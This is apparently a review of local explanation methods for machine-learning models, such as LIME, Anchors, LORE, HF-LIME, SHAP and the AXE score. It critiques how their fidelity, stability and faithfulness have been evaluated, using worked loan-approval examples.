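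Guidotti and colleagues compared LORE with Anchors on the income, COMPAS and German credit data. They ran each method ten times per input and measured how much the features in the rules overlapped, using average Jaccard similarity. The table shows the results for neural networks (NN) and support vector machines (SVM).

| Data | NN, LORE | NN, Anchors | SVM, LORE | SVM, Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
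| Income | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| COMPAS | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| German credit | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.32 |

LORE was more stable in all six cases, though only slightly on COMPAS. Its rules also had higher coverage than anchors at a similar average precision. But LORE has no precision threshold, so a particular rule's precision can fall well below that average.

They compared LORE with LIME by measuring how often each surrogate gave the same output as the black box for the explained input. LORE scored higher in six of nine combinations of model and data. Its lead was largest for the random forest on COMPAS (94.1% against 82.6%), while LIME did better for the neural network on income (99.8% against 91.8%). They tried LIME with between two and ten features and used its best result, which favoured LIME. LORE also had higher fidelity, but they define fidelity as agreement on the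 copies used to fit the surrogate, so the two methods were probably tested on different inputs.

The counterfactual rules were much less reliable than the main ones. When Guidotti and colleagues changed inputs according to these rules, the black box gave the tree's predicted output only 59% of the time, averaged over datasets and models. The other ways of generating neighbours that they tried reached at most 50%. A clerk who raised her income to just above 900, following LORE's rule, could easily be refused again. The tree's boundary may be at 900 when the model's is slightly higher, and LORE changes the input as little as possible, which leaves no margin for such an error.

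### Reusing earlier rules

A solver needs access to the model's internals, so sampling is often the only option for a large language model available only through an API, and it is slow. *MAnchors* reports that Anchors took an average of 513 seconds per sentence to explain how the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model classified sentiment.

MAnchors saves time by reusing earlier rules. When it explains an input from scratch, it stores an unfinished rule that has a precision of about 0.8 and still covers many inputs. When a new input resembles a stored one, MAnchors replaces each condition in the stored rule with the most similar feature of the new input. For example, "best" in the rule for one sentence might become "nice" in the rule for another. The normal search then continues from the adapted rule, adding conditions until it reaches the precision threshold.

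| Task and black box | Anchors, seconds | MAnchors, seconds | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, random forest | 8.51 | 4.02 | 2.11 |
| Income, neural network | 0.23 | 0.12 | 1.87 |
| Income, boosted trees | 0.18 | 0.10 | 1.76 |
| Sentiment, random forest | 32.10 | 18.92 | 1.69 |
| Sentiment, Llama 3 | 513.06 | 58.70 | 8.74 |
| Images, YOLOv8 | 61.34 | 31.91 | 1.92 |

For Llama 3, precision stayed almost the same, while average coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09 and the average rule grew from 4.3 conditions to 5.4. Coverage fell more, from 0.17 to 0.13, in a test with Gemma 2, a smaller language model, on film-review sentences, where the method ran 4.56 times as fast. Because the method starts from stored rules, the explanation an applicant receives can also depend on whose applications it explained earlier.

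Both methods used a δ of 0.6, which the paper describes as the default, whereas the original Anchors experiments used 0.05. By the paper's definition, a rule with a δ of 0.6 needs only a 40% probability of reaching 95% precision. The speed comparison is still fair because both methods used the same setting, but the rules carry a much weaker guarantee than a reader might assume from the 0.95 threshold.

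## A 2025 successor to LIME and the choice of test inputs

Many papers present a new version of LIME and a table in which it beats the original. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) is a typical recent example. It presents HF-LIME (high-fidelity LIME) and reports that the method reduced LIME's error by an average of 64.8% on tabular data. Most of that reduction comes from an older method that HF-LIME builds on, and some of it probably comes from the choice of test inputs.

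### Two changes to LIME

Knab and colleagues note that a surrogate can approximate the black box poorly either because the altered copies miss the model's behaviour near the input or because the surrogate is too simple. HF-LIME changes both the copies and the surrogate.

LIME wastes queries because it draws its copies from the whole range of the data and then gives the distant ones little weight. Take a wine dataset with 13 columns, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1, and a wine that is average in every column. If the columns are independent, only about 7 copies in a billion will be within 0.3 of that wine on all 13.

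HF-LIME takes its solution from *LEMON* (2023), by Collaris, Gajane and colleagues, which draws the copies from a ball around the input x:

1. Choose a random direction.
2. Choose a random distance r, with probability proportional to K(r) · rⁿ⁻¹, where K is the kernel and n is the number of columns.
3. Move that distance from x in that direction, and query the black box there.

The factor rⁿ⁻¹ accounts for the greater space at larger distances. With LIME's bell-shaped kernel, the result is almost the same as adding normal noise to every column, with a standard deviation equal to the kernel width σ. The radius of the ball is set so that 99.9% of these noisy copies would fall inside it.

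The second change replaces the linear surrogate with multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS), whose slope can change. MARS builds the surrogate from hinge functions such as max(0, x − t), which is zero up to the point t and then rises in a straight line. It takes each t from the values in the copies and adds terms step by step.

Suppose a bank's model gives a 0.5 probability of approval to anyone with an income of at least 50,000, and takes off 0.02 for every 1,000 below that. If the copies are spread evenly between 40,000 and 60,000, the best straight line rises by 0.01 per 1,000 throughout. MARS can match the model exactly with income in thousands:

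g = 0.5 − 0.02 · max(0, 50 − income)

An applicant earning 55,000 would gain nothing from a higher income. The hinge shows this, while the straight line wrongly implies that more income would help. MARS can also multiply hinges for different features together, so it can represent interactions that a linear surrogate misses.

### Ninety comparisons

Shrestha and colleagues used five tabular datasets, on wine, diabetes, breast cancer, credit and liver disease. On each, they explained a naive Bayes classifier, a random forest and a neural network, using six kernel widths. To score an explanation, they sampled 50,000 new points around the input and calculated the root mean squared error (RMSE) between the surrogate's output and the black box's probability.

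The table shows the average errors for the neural network on the wine data. The second column is calculated from LIME's sampling rule, explained below, and is not in the paper. The width of 2.7 is LIME's default for data with 13 columns.

| Kernel width, also the spread of the test inputs | Spread of LIME's weighted copies | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.064 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
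| 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.101 | 0.040 | 0.019 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.219 | 0.142 | 0.051 |
| 1.0 | 0.71 | 0.262 | 0.205 | 0.106 |
| 2.7 | 0.94 | 0.499 | 0.273 | 0.202 |
| 4.0 | 0.97 | 0.811 | 0.339 | 0.203 |

HF-LIME had a lower error than LIME in all 90 combinations of dataset, classifier and width. It beat LEMON in 83, tied in five and lost in two.

LEMON is the most useful part of this design because it uses HF-LIME's sampler but keeps the linear surrogate. Without it, a reader might have credited MARS with all of HF-LIME's improvement over LIME. LEMON reduced LIME's error by an average of 47.0%. Averaged over all 90 combinations, the errors are 0.278 for LIME, 0.132 for LEMON and 0.097 for HF-LIME, so about four-fifths of the improvement came with the sampler.

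A fourth method, MARS fitted to LIME's own weighted copies, would have shown whether MARS helps without the new sampler. BMB-LIME (2024) is close to this, as it fits weighted MARS models to repeated resamples of the copies. Shrestha and colleagues describe it as related work but do not include it in the comparison.

HF-LIME's error was on average 32% lower than LEMON's. This is the mean of 90 percentage reductions, so it gives the same weight to reductions in small errors as in large ones. On the diabetes data with a neural network and a width of 0.1, for example, the error fell by 93%, from 0.015 to 0.001, although both surrogates were nearly perfect. The average reduction was 47% at a width of 0.1 and 22% at a width of 4. By classifier, it was 47% for random forests, 26% for naive Bayes and 23% for neural networks. For the neural network at the default width, HF-LIME's error was 4% lower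 than LEMON's on the diabetes and credit data, and 26% higher on the breast cancer data.

Shrestha and colleagues also describe HF-LIME as more stable because its error varied less from one input to another. This differs from stability between runs, since an explainer could have the same error on every applicant and still give each applicant different reasons on every run.

### Testing on the new sampler's own inputs

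The 50,000 test inputs come from the same ball sampler, with the same width, as the copies used to fit LEMON and HF-LIME, so both methods were tested on the kind of input they had been fitted to. Shrestha and colleagues reply that the comparison with LIME is fair because the sampler follows LIME's kernel, so the distribution of its copies roughly matches the weights LIME gives its own.

This is a good answer for narrow kernels but not for wide ones. Suppose LIME draws each column from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of the training data, and that standard deviation is 1. After weighting, its copies have a standard deviation of

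σ / √(1 + σ²)

At a width of 0.1, the spread of LIME's weighted copies is almost the same as that of the test inputs. At the default width, the weighted copies have a spread of 0.94 and the test inputs have a spread of 2.7. The centres also differ, with LIME's weighted copies centred only 12% of the way from the average wine to the wine being explained. As the kernel widens, the weighted copies stay within the range of LIME's original copies, but the test inputs move further out, where LIME's surrogate has to extrapolate.

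The scores fit this explanation. The black box outputs a probability, so a surrogate that always output 0.5 would have an error of at most 0.5. LIME's error was above 0.5 in 14 of the 90 combinations, and reached 0.985 for the neural network on the breast cancer data at the default width. With enough copies, a surrogate fitted by least squares should do at least as well as a constant on inputs like those it was fitted to. So at wide kernels, much of LIME's error probably comes from testing it on inputs unlike those it was fitted to.

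The calculation assumes that LIME used the columns' actual values. By default, LIME groups those values into bands, and *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) notes that, before weighting, the resulting copies resemble a global neighbourhood more than a local one. These copies also stay within the range of the data, so the mismatch would remain. Shrestha and colleagues do not state which version they ran.

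The choice has been disputed before. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) proposed finding the black box's decision boundary first and sampling copies around it, and reported much better local fidelity than LIME. *bLIMEy* (2019) objected that the two methods were not comparable because the experiments ran LIME with its bands switched off.

### A default that is hardly local

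Shrestha and colleagues give LIME's default width as 0.75√n and agree that it is too large to be truly local. Barrera-Vicent, Paluzo-Hidalgo and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2023) explain where the number may come from in *The metric-aware kernel-width choice for LIME*. LIME measures distances between strings of ones and zeros, which can be at most √n apart, so the default is 75% of the largest possible distance. The ball sampler applies the same number to distances between actual values, which have no such maximum.

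In a credit model with 13 columns, income might have a mean of 40,000 and a standard deviation of 15,000. For an applicant with an average income, the incomes in the test inputs at the default width would have a standard deviation of about 40,600, and roughly one in six would be negative. A low error on such inputs has little to do with how well the explanation describes applicants like this one.

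Very narrow kernels have the opposite problem. For naive Bayes on the wine data, a width of 0.1 gives errors of 0.009 for LIME and 0.003 for both other methods. LIME's error is low even though almost none of its copies are nearby. The model's output barely changes in such a small region, so a surrogate that always repeated the original prediction would probably have a low error too.

In *LIME and Neighborhood*, Kopper shows that a wide kernel can reverse the sign of a slope in an explanation. He trained a random forest on data in which the output rises and falls in waves. At one input, LIME gave a slope of −4.5 with a kernel width of 0.08, which matched the forest's local behaviour, but an average slope of +0.64 with a width of 2. In another test, one feature had a slope of 5 up to a certain value and no effect beyond it, much like income in the bank example. LIME's linear surrogate found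 the correct local slope with widths between about 0.1 and 0.7. A straight line with a better kernel width may therefore achieve part of what MARS gains by bending.

### The price of a closer fit

MARS can reproduce any straight line, because max(0, x − t) minus max(0, t − x) equals x − t. With enough copies, it should therefore fit about as well as a linear surrogate or better, so its lower error is unsurprising. The test was still useful because the 50,000 test inputs were new draws, and a surrogate that fit only its own copies would have done badly on them.

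The difficulty is that a closer fit usually takes a longer explanation. In the "not bad" example, a surrogate with one additional term for the pair of words matches the black box exactly:

g = 0.4 − 0.2 · not − 0.3 · bad + 1.0 · (not and bad)

This describes the interaction that LIME's weights don't show. But it uses four numbers to describe four outputs, so it could have matched any four outputs. At the extreme, a surrogate identical to the black box would have no error but wouldn't explain anything.

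Researchers have replaced LIME's linear model with many other surrogates, including quadratic functions, decision trees and random forests. Shrestha and colleagues argue that trees approximate non-linear behaviour less accurately than MARS. However, a short tree gives a rule that a loan officer can follow. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) proposes another surrogate and also measures fidelity on altered copies generated around the input. A random forest of several hundred trees might fit better than any of these, but it would be about as hard to read as the original model.

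MARS is somewhere in between. Its settings include the number of terms and the number of features that one term can combine, but Shrestha and colleagues report neither value. They say that MARS is about as interpretable as linear regression. In the published version, *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2026), Shrestha, Dubey and Liu cite the BMB-LIME paper for this claim, but they did not test it on readers.

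They also measured the error of the full MARS surrogate, while a user would see only one number per feature. To calculate that number, they add up the coefficients of all the terms that involve the feature. For the applicant on 55,000, the only term has a coefficient of −0.02, so income would get −0.02. A user would conclude that income counts against approval, but a higher income never lowers the probability and makes no difference at 55,000. The attribution is wrong even though the surrogate has no error in this example. Linear regression does not have this problem, because its coefficients and intercept are the whole surrogate.

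### Copies that follow the data

A ball around the input includes every nearby combination of values, whether or not those values occur together in practice, so it can contain impossible applicants as well as plausible ones. Explainers that query a model on unrealistic inputs can give a wrong account of how it behaves on real ones.

Several methods therefore draw copies that resemble the training data. Shrestha and colleagues mention MPS-LIME (2020), which accounts for dependencies between features, and CVAE-LIME (2025), which uses a conditional variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to generate examples similar to its training data.

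*POMELO* (Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2026) applies the idea to photographs. One of its samplers is a normalizing flow, a network that turns images into lists of numbers and such lists back into images. It mixes the original image's list with a random one, in equal parts on average, and converts the result back into an image. The new image is a realistic variation, such as a face with a different expression or hair, instead of a face with grey patches.

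Every patch in such an image changes a little, so none is simply "present" or "absent". POMELO scores each patch between 0 and 1 for how close it is to the original, and fits a linear surrogate to those scores.

Ademi and colleagues' samplers need the black box's training data or something similar, while LIME needs little or no training data. A bank that queries a supplier's model may have neither. Someone also has to train the generator, and generating hundreds of images for each explanation takes a lot of computation. For one sampler, Ademi and colleagues left out a step that might have made the images more consistent, because the step was too slow.

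Ademi and colleagues want copies to be realistic, varied and close to the original, but these aims also conflict. Copies identical to the original would be perfectly realistic and close, but would reveal nothing about the model. More varied copies are usually further from the original.

Realistic copies can also make two features hard to tell apart. If overdrafts and missed payments always occurred together, ridge regression (LIME's default surrogate, according to Barrera-Vicent and colleagues) would split the weight equally between them, even if the model used only one. Unrealistic copies that contain one without the other would separate their effects. The choice between realistic and unrealistic copies also distinguishes conditional from marginal Shapley values. Ademi and colleagues accept that POMELO explains the model and the data together.

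They also found that descriptive accuracy, one of their quality scores, depended closely on which sampler produced the explanation. The problem with HF-LIME's test inputs therefore extends beyond ball samplers and tabular data.

### A fair comparison with LIME

A comparison that shows whether a new explainer really improves on LIME would need four things:

1. **A tuned baseline.** LIME's kernel width should be chosen on separate inputs with as much care as the new method's settings, and the paper should state whether the bands were on. Barrera-Vicent and colleagues show how much a mismatch can matter. They explained a random forest trained on breast cancer data, and scored how well LIME's coefficients agreed between runs on a scale up to 100. LIME scored 99.4 with its usual distance measure. It fell to 9.5 when they changed the measure but kept the width, and returned to 99.4 when they adjusted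 the width to suit. A researcher who tested only the middle version would have concluded that LIME was broken.

2. **An equal query budget.** Each method should query the black box the same number of times. Shrestha and colleagues do not report how many copies any of the three methods used. If a method also needs training data or a trained generator, the paper should list that cost separately.

3. **Explanations of equal size.** Five weights should compete with five terms, counting each bending point and each product as something the reader has to take in. The score should also apply to the explanation that the user sees, which for HF-LIME is the list of feature contributions.

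4. **Test inputs that favour no method.** Real cases kept out of training are one option, though few of them may be close to any given input when there are 32 columns. Another is to test every explainer on copies from every sampler in the comparison. If HF-LIME beat a tuned LIME on LIME's copies as well as its own, its lead would be hard to dismiss. A constant surrogate that repeats the original prediction should be in the table too, since a low error means little in a region where the constant does just as well.

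## Tests on models whose correct explanation is known

Lundberg and Lee remark that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. Researchers can therefore test an explainer by letting it query a transparent model, such as a linear regression, as if it were a black box, and then comparing the attribution with the model's workings. Ribeiro and colleagues did this in 2016 when they counted how many of the words used by a model appeared in LIME's explanations. Later tests also check how much credit each feature gets, but researchers disagree about the correct amount even for a linear model.

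### Three kinds of importance in one linear model

Suppose a bank's model scores applicants by

score = 3 · (years in current job) + 1 · (years of credit history)

The average applicant has 5 years in the job and 10 years of credit history, which gives a score of 25. One applicant has 6 years in the job and 16 years of credit history, which gives a score of 34.

| Definition of importance | Job | Credit history | Ranked first |
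|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 3 | 1 | Job |
| Coefficient × value | 18 | 16 | Job |
| Coefficient × distance from the mean | 3 | 6 | Credit history |

The coefficients show how much one more year would add, which is the same for every applicant. The last row uses marginal Shapley values to break down why this applicant scored nine points above average. If the coefficients are the correct explanation, an explainer that returns slopes scores perfectly, while exact SHAP values rank the features backwards. The results are reversed if the last row is the correct explanation.

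The middle definition depends on where a feature's scale starts. If the bank recorded the year the job began (2020) instead of its length in 2026, the model could make identical predictions with a coefficient of −3 and a larger intercept. The job's contribution under this definition would change from 18 to −6,060, but its coefficient times its distance from the mean would still be 3.

### A winner that changed with the scaling

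In *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021) used each feature's coefficient multiplied by its value as the correct explanation for logistic regression on 20 tabular datasets. They explained the log odds, which, unlike the probability, are a sum of the features' contributions. Besides LIME and KernelSHAP, they tested local permutation importance, which replaces one feature's value with values from other rows and averages the change in the model's output.

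The table shows the average rank correlation with the key for three ways of scaling the numerical columns. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and −1 means the reverse order.

| Scaling | LIME | KernelSHAP | Permutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| By mean and standard deviation | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| To a range from 0 to 1 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| By median and middle half of the data | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.30 |

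Permutation scored best with the first scaling and KernelSHAP with the other two, although scaling barely affected the models' accuracy. When the researchers kept the first scaling but replaced rank correlation with cosine or Euclidean similarity, LIME scored best. Results also varied widely between datasets. With the first scaling, KernelSHAP's correlation was −0.30 on the insurance data, and LIME's was 0.05 on the donor data.

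The researchers could not explain why scaling mattered, but perhaps it did partly because it changes the correct explanation. After the first scaling, a column's value is its distance from the mean, and after the second, its distance from the minimum.

They were also surprised that permutation beat KernelSHAP, since permutation does not try to divide the prediction among the features. But for an additive output, replacing a feature's value with values from other rows changes the output, on average, by exactly the feature's marginal Shapley value with the sign reversed. The two methods should therefore rank the features identically if they use the same reference data. The gap probably comes from how the study ran KernelSHAP, so it is weak evidence about Shapley values.

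The journal version, *Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?* (2023), continued this work. According to a summary on the lead author's website (*evaluating local explanations with mias*), LIME and KernelSHAP explained linear regression faithfully but failed on logistic regression and naive Bayes, which multiplies the evidence from each feature.

### Additive explainers on additive models

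Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, extended the test to models with curves and interactions. Each model is a sum of parts:

F(x) = f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m

A part can use one feature or several together, and its true contribution is the number it adds to the output. The researchers generated 2,000 random formulas with up to 1,024 features. They also used real data to train neural networks with this structure and generalised additive models (GAMs), which add up smooth curves.

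The tests covered LIME, KernelSHAP and three other explainers. SHAPR estimates conditional Shapley values, MAPLE fits a linear surrogate to training cases chosen by a random forest, and PDP averages the model's output over the data while holding one feature fixed.

These explainers give one number per feature, so they cannot show a pair's joint contribution. Carmichael and Scheirer's MatchEffects algorithm therefore groups features that the model combines. For the model x₁x₂ + x₃, it compares the explainer's total for x₁ and x₂ with the product x₁x₂, and its number for x₃ with x₃. This comparison can't detect credit given to x₁ that belongs to x₂. If one interaction linked every feature, the comparison would check only the total. They therefore also report how closely the explainer's features match the model's parts, on a scale up to 1, where x₁x₂ + x₃ would get 0.75.

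The next table shows the errors on real data as cosine distances. The distance is 0 if the explainer's contributions are proportional to the true ones and 1 if the two sets are at right angles. SHAPR has no results for data with categorical columns.

| Data and model | LIME | KernelSHAP | SHAPR | MAPLE | PDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, GAM | 0.709 | 0.001 | 0.111 | 0.652 | 0.340 |
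| House prices, network | 0.182 | 0.001 | 0.209 | 0.431 | 0.278 |
| COMPAS, GAM | 0.781 | 0.000 | – | 0.863 | 0.821 |
| COMPAS, network | 0.062 | 0.001 | – | 0.274 | 0.328 |
| Home credit, GAM | 0.949 | 0.003 | – | 0.962 | 0.795 |
| Home credit, network | 0.193 | 0.001 | – | 0.270 | 0.761 |
| Digit images, network | 0.253 | 0.049 | 0.175 | 0.318 | 0.660 |

KernelSHAP also did best on the random formulas, but every explainer's error grew as the formulas gained features and interactions. LIME produced explanations for only 39% of the formulas, compared with 91% for KernelSHAP. It typically failed when the formula was undefined for some of its altered copies, for example because it required the logarithm of a negative number. The large formulas that LIME could explain were relatively simple, so its average error misleadingly appears to fall as the number of features rises.

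KernelSHAP's near-zero errors follow from how the test defines a contribution. With marginal filling, the Shapley values in a group always add up to the group's contribution minus its average, and the researchers add that average back before scoring. Exact Shapley values would therefore have no error on any model in this test. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2023) establishes a general correspondence between Shapley values and generalized additive models. The test shows that KernelSHAP approximates Shapley values well on these datasets, but not that Shapley values are the best explanation.

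LIME could describe a model perfectly near the input and still get the wrong answer on this test, which takes LIME's slope for a feature times the feature's value as the contribution. Suppose one part of a model is x² and the input is x = 3, so the true contribution is 9. The best straight line near that point is 6x − 9. Its slope times the value is 18, twice the true contribution, because the remaining −9 goes into the intercept.

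The settings may also have hurt LIME. Carmichael and Scheirer mostly used the explainers' default settings without tuning them, but they turned off KernelSHAP's feature selection because it would have removed far too many features.

### Thirty-five glass boxes

In *Through the looking glass*, Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2023) trained 35 transparent "glass box" models on 14 tabular datasets. Every dataset had a decision tree and either a linear or a logistic regression, and the seven classification datasets also had a naive Bayes model. For linear models, they treated the coefficients as the correct explanation, and LIME did better than SHAP.

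A model's most important features were those with the largest coefficients in a regression, and all those on the input's path in a tree. The researchers averaged five explanations per input and took the explainer's top features to be those with weights in the top 5% of the range. Precision is the share of these top features that were among the model's most important features, and recall is the share of the model's most important features that the explainer found. The table shows the published results averaged over the datasets.

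| Model | Precision, LIME | Precision, SHAP | Recall, LIME | Recall, SHAP | Rank correlation, LIME | Rank correlation, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Linear or logistic regression | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.68 |

SHAP did worst on the regressions. For a linear regression on students' exam results, its precision was 0.08 and LIME's was 1.00. The study used LinearSHAP here instead of KernelSHAP. LinearSHAP takes the coefficients from the model and multiplies each by the feature's distance from its mean, so its explanation was exactly right by SHAP's own definition. In the two-feature example above, LinearSHAP would put credit history first and get a precision of zero. Velmurugan and colleagues acknowledge that SHAP values measure something other than importance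 to the model.

LIME's failures are harder to justify, because it is supposed to find slopes. On the property and wine-quality data, which have only continuous columns, its precision for linear regression was 0.40 and 0.43, even though its surrogate was also linear. Its precision was 1.00 on three datasets with mostly or only categorical columns. The researchers point to the different ways LIME alters continuous and categorical columns. If they left LIME's default bands on, Garreau and von Luxburg's result would also explain the errors, since the bands multiply each column's coefficient by a different amount.

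LIME did even worse on naive Bayes, with a precision of only 0.06 on COMPAS and on a mushroom dataset. Velmurugan and colleagues attribute this to the curved relationship between the features and the output, which a straight line fits badly. The explanations they treated as correct may also be partly at fault, because they measured a feature's importance by subtracting its likelihood in one class from its likelihood in the other, although the model multiplies likelihoods. Suppose an applicant shares their job with 90% of approved applicants and 60% of refused ones, and their postcode with 10% and 1%. The differences are 30 and 9 percentage points, so the job ranks first. But the job multiplies the odds of approval by 1.5, while the postcode multiplies them by 10. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues used the logarithm of the ratio of the likelihoods, which would rank the postcode first.

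Recall on trees is also low because few weights fall in the top 5% of the range. If a path contains six features and only one weight is that high, recall can't exceed one sixth, however good the explanation is.

The study also tested LINDA-BN, which fits a Bayesian network around the input, and ACV, which looks for small sets of features that almost determine the output. Neither was designed to produce attributions, and both ranked features poorly. LINDA-BN's average correlation with the correct explanation never exceeded 0.13.

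### Whose fault is a low score?

*The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (Akhavan Rahnama, 2023) argues that most tests can't distinguish a bad explanation from a badly behaved model. In one example, an image network recognises an indigo bunting and LIME highlights the patches that show the bird's body. When a deletion test removes those patches, the network still predicts a bird. LIME gets a low score, but the reason may be that the network is unreliable on photographs with parts removed.

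Other tests have similar problems:

- A stability test penalises an explanation that changes sharply near a decision boundary, even if the model's behaviour changes just as sharply there.
- A test on artificial data uses the rule that generated the labels as its key, but the model may have learned a different rule.
- A randomisation test scrambles a network's weights and expects the explanations to change, but the scrambled network may still work partly as before.
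- In a user study, people may do badly because they misunderstand the task.

The deletion example is debatable. LIME fits its surrogate to the network's outputs on copies of the photograph with missing patches, so a test can fairly penalise LIME for predicting those outputs wrongly. But the result does not show whether the body mattered to the network's output on the intact photograph.

Akhavan Rahnama proposes taking the correct explanation from a transparent model and testing explanation methods on that same model, so that the model cannot be the source of any error. The correct explanation is again coefficient × value, now called the model-intrinsic additive score. Akhavan Rahnama rejects plain coefficients, which the OpenXAI benchmark uses, because they are the same for every input.

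This removes one possible source of error, but the measure can still be wrong. With coefficient × value as the answer key, the job's contribution would still change from 18 to −6,060 when the bank changed how it recorded the job. Akhavan Rahnama also criticises deletion tests for giving no importance to a feature that has its average value, but coefficient × value does the same once the columns have been scaled to a mean of zero. Akhavan Rahnama acknowledges that the choice of similarity measure matters and concludes that evaluation remains an open problem.

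### From simple models to complex ones

A good result on a transparent model is weak evidence that an explainer will work on a neural network. An explainer that fitted one linear model to the whole dataset would find the coefficients of any linear regression, but it would be useless for a network that weighs features differently for different applicants. LIME has some of this advantage on linear models because its surrogate is also linear.

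Failing these tests is more informative than passing them. Carmichael and Scheirer argue that an explainer that does badly on additive models should not be expected to do well on ordinary neural networks, which have more interactions between features. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues likewise recommend using these tests to reject bad explainers early. But a failure counts against an explainer only if the known correct explanation uses the same definition of importance as the explainer. Otherwise, the test would reject LinearSHAP for correctly computing SHAP values.

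The growing errors on the random formulas suggest that good results on simple models will not fully carry over to more complex ones. But researchers can't keep making the test models more complex, because eventually there is no unique answer key. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018) notes that no single additive explanation perfectly describes a model with interactions. In the "not bad" example, "not" contributes −0.2 or +0.8 depending on whether "bad" is already there, so it has no single correct contribution.

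### Scoring without an answer key

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, propose a score called AXE that needs no answer key and so can be used on complex models too. In their opening example, a neural network predicts that a patient has diabetes. SHAP counts the patient's body mass index against that prediction, while Integrated Gradients counts it in favour. AXE is meant to help users choose between such explanations, and it rests on three principles:

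- Local contextualisation: the score should not always favour the same explanation for different inputs. A key made of coefficients does.
- Model relativism: the score should not always favour the same explanation for different models. An image test that rewards highlighting the bird does, even if a model relies on the background.
- On-manifold evaluation: the score should not depend on the model's outputs for unrealistic inputs. Deletion tests do.

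Rawal and colleagues add that scores based on agreement with an answer key can be very coarse. A given explanation would get the same result on each of the six scores they examine whether the model's coefficients were 0.99 and 0.01, 0.99 and 0.98, or 0.02 and 0.01. Part of their argument applies only to plain coefficients, since coefficient × value changes with both the input and the model.

AXE scores an explanation by how well its top features predict the model's output:

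1. Take the n features that the explanation ranks as most important.
2. Use only those features, together with the dataset, to predict the model's output for the input.
3. Compare this prediction with the model's actual output, and average the results over the dataset.

The bank model described earlier refuses everyone with a missed payment and ignores overdrafts. An explainer that always ranks the missed payment first would score 100% with n = 1, because that feature determines the output. One that always ranks the overdraft first would score 80%, because in that example whether someone has an overdraft matches whether they missed a payment in four cases out of five.

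Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on fairwashing, in which someone manipulates an explanation to hide a model's use of a protected characteristic. For example, a model could use race to decide on real applicants but switch to a harmless feature whenever an input looks like one of LIME's artificial copies. LIME would then report the harmless feature, and a deletion test could confirm it. AXE would use only real applicants, and the harmless feature does not predict the model's outputs for them. The researchers report that AXE detected fairwashed explanations produced by a published attack.

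AXE also has weaknesses. If a model refuses 96% of applicants, almost any feature will predict its output 96% of the time, so an explanation's score has to be compared with that of a random explanation. If features are ranked by absolute weight, reversing every sign in an attribution would also leave the score unchanged.

The overdraft's 80% points to a more serious problem, because the model never uses overdrafts. AXE measures whether a feature predicts the output, which makes it closer to conditional Shapley values than to marginal ones. If postcode almost perfectly predicted race in the bank's data, an explanation that named postcode would score nearly as well as one that named race, even if the model used only race.

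## Benchmarks that rank many explainers

Researchers usually don't know the correct explanations for the models they most want to explain. To rank explainers on such models, they often change the input in ways that should affect the output if the explanation is right, then check how the output changes. Among comparisons published in 2026, one put LIME slightly above SHAP, another put it well below SHAP, and a third ranked it last of five methods for faithfulness. The rankings conflict because the researchers measured different things, ran the explainers with different settings and used different data.

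### Removal tests on one refused applicant

Suppose a bank's model gives an applicant a 0.9 probability of refusal. She has a missed payment, high debt and a short credit history. A tester can remove any of these problems by replacing her value for that feature with that of an ordinary approved applicant.

| Faults left in the application | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|
| All three | 0.9 |
| Missed payment and high debt | 0.8 |
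| High debt and short history | 0.7 |
| Missed payment and short history | 0.6 |
| Missed payment alone | 0.5 |
| High debt alone | 0.3 |
| Short history alone | 0.2 |
| None | 0.1 |

The Shapley values are 0.35 for the missed payment, 0.30 for the debt and 0.15 for the short history. A simpler explainer, leave-one-out, removes one feature at a time and uses the drop in the model's output as that feature's weight. Its weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 respectively, so it ranks the debt first, whereas SHAP ranks the missed payment first.

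Two common tests come from a benchmark for text classifiers by DeYoung and colleagues (2020). Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, write them as

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R)

Here s is the model's score for the output being explained, and R is the set of features that the explanation ranks highest. A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the features in R should lower the score, and low sufficiency, because those features alone should be enough to keep the score up.

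A deletion curve extends the first test to the whole ranking. The tester removes the features one by one, starting with the highest ranked, and records the output at each step. If the missed payment goes first and the debt second, the probabilities are 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A good ranking makes the curve fall quickly, so a low average is better. An insertion curve starts with all the features removed and restores them in the same order. A good ranking makes the output rise quickly, so a high average is better.

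| Test | SHAP (missed payment first) | Leave-one-out (debt first) | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, top feature | 0.2 | 0.3 | Leave-one-out |
| Sufficiency, top feature | 0.4 | 0.6 | SHAP |
| Average of deletion curve | 0.475 | 0.450 | Leave-one-out |
| Average of insertion curve | 0.575 | 0.525 | SHAP |

Much of the effect of high debt comes from its combination with a short history, so removing the high debt lowers the probability most. The missed payment raises the probability more by itself. Both rankings are reasonable, and both beat a random order, which averages 0.508 on either curve.

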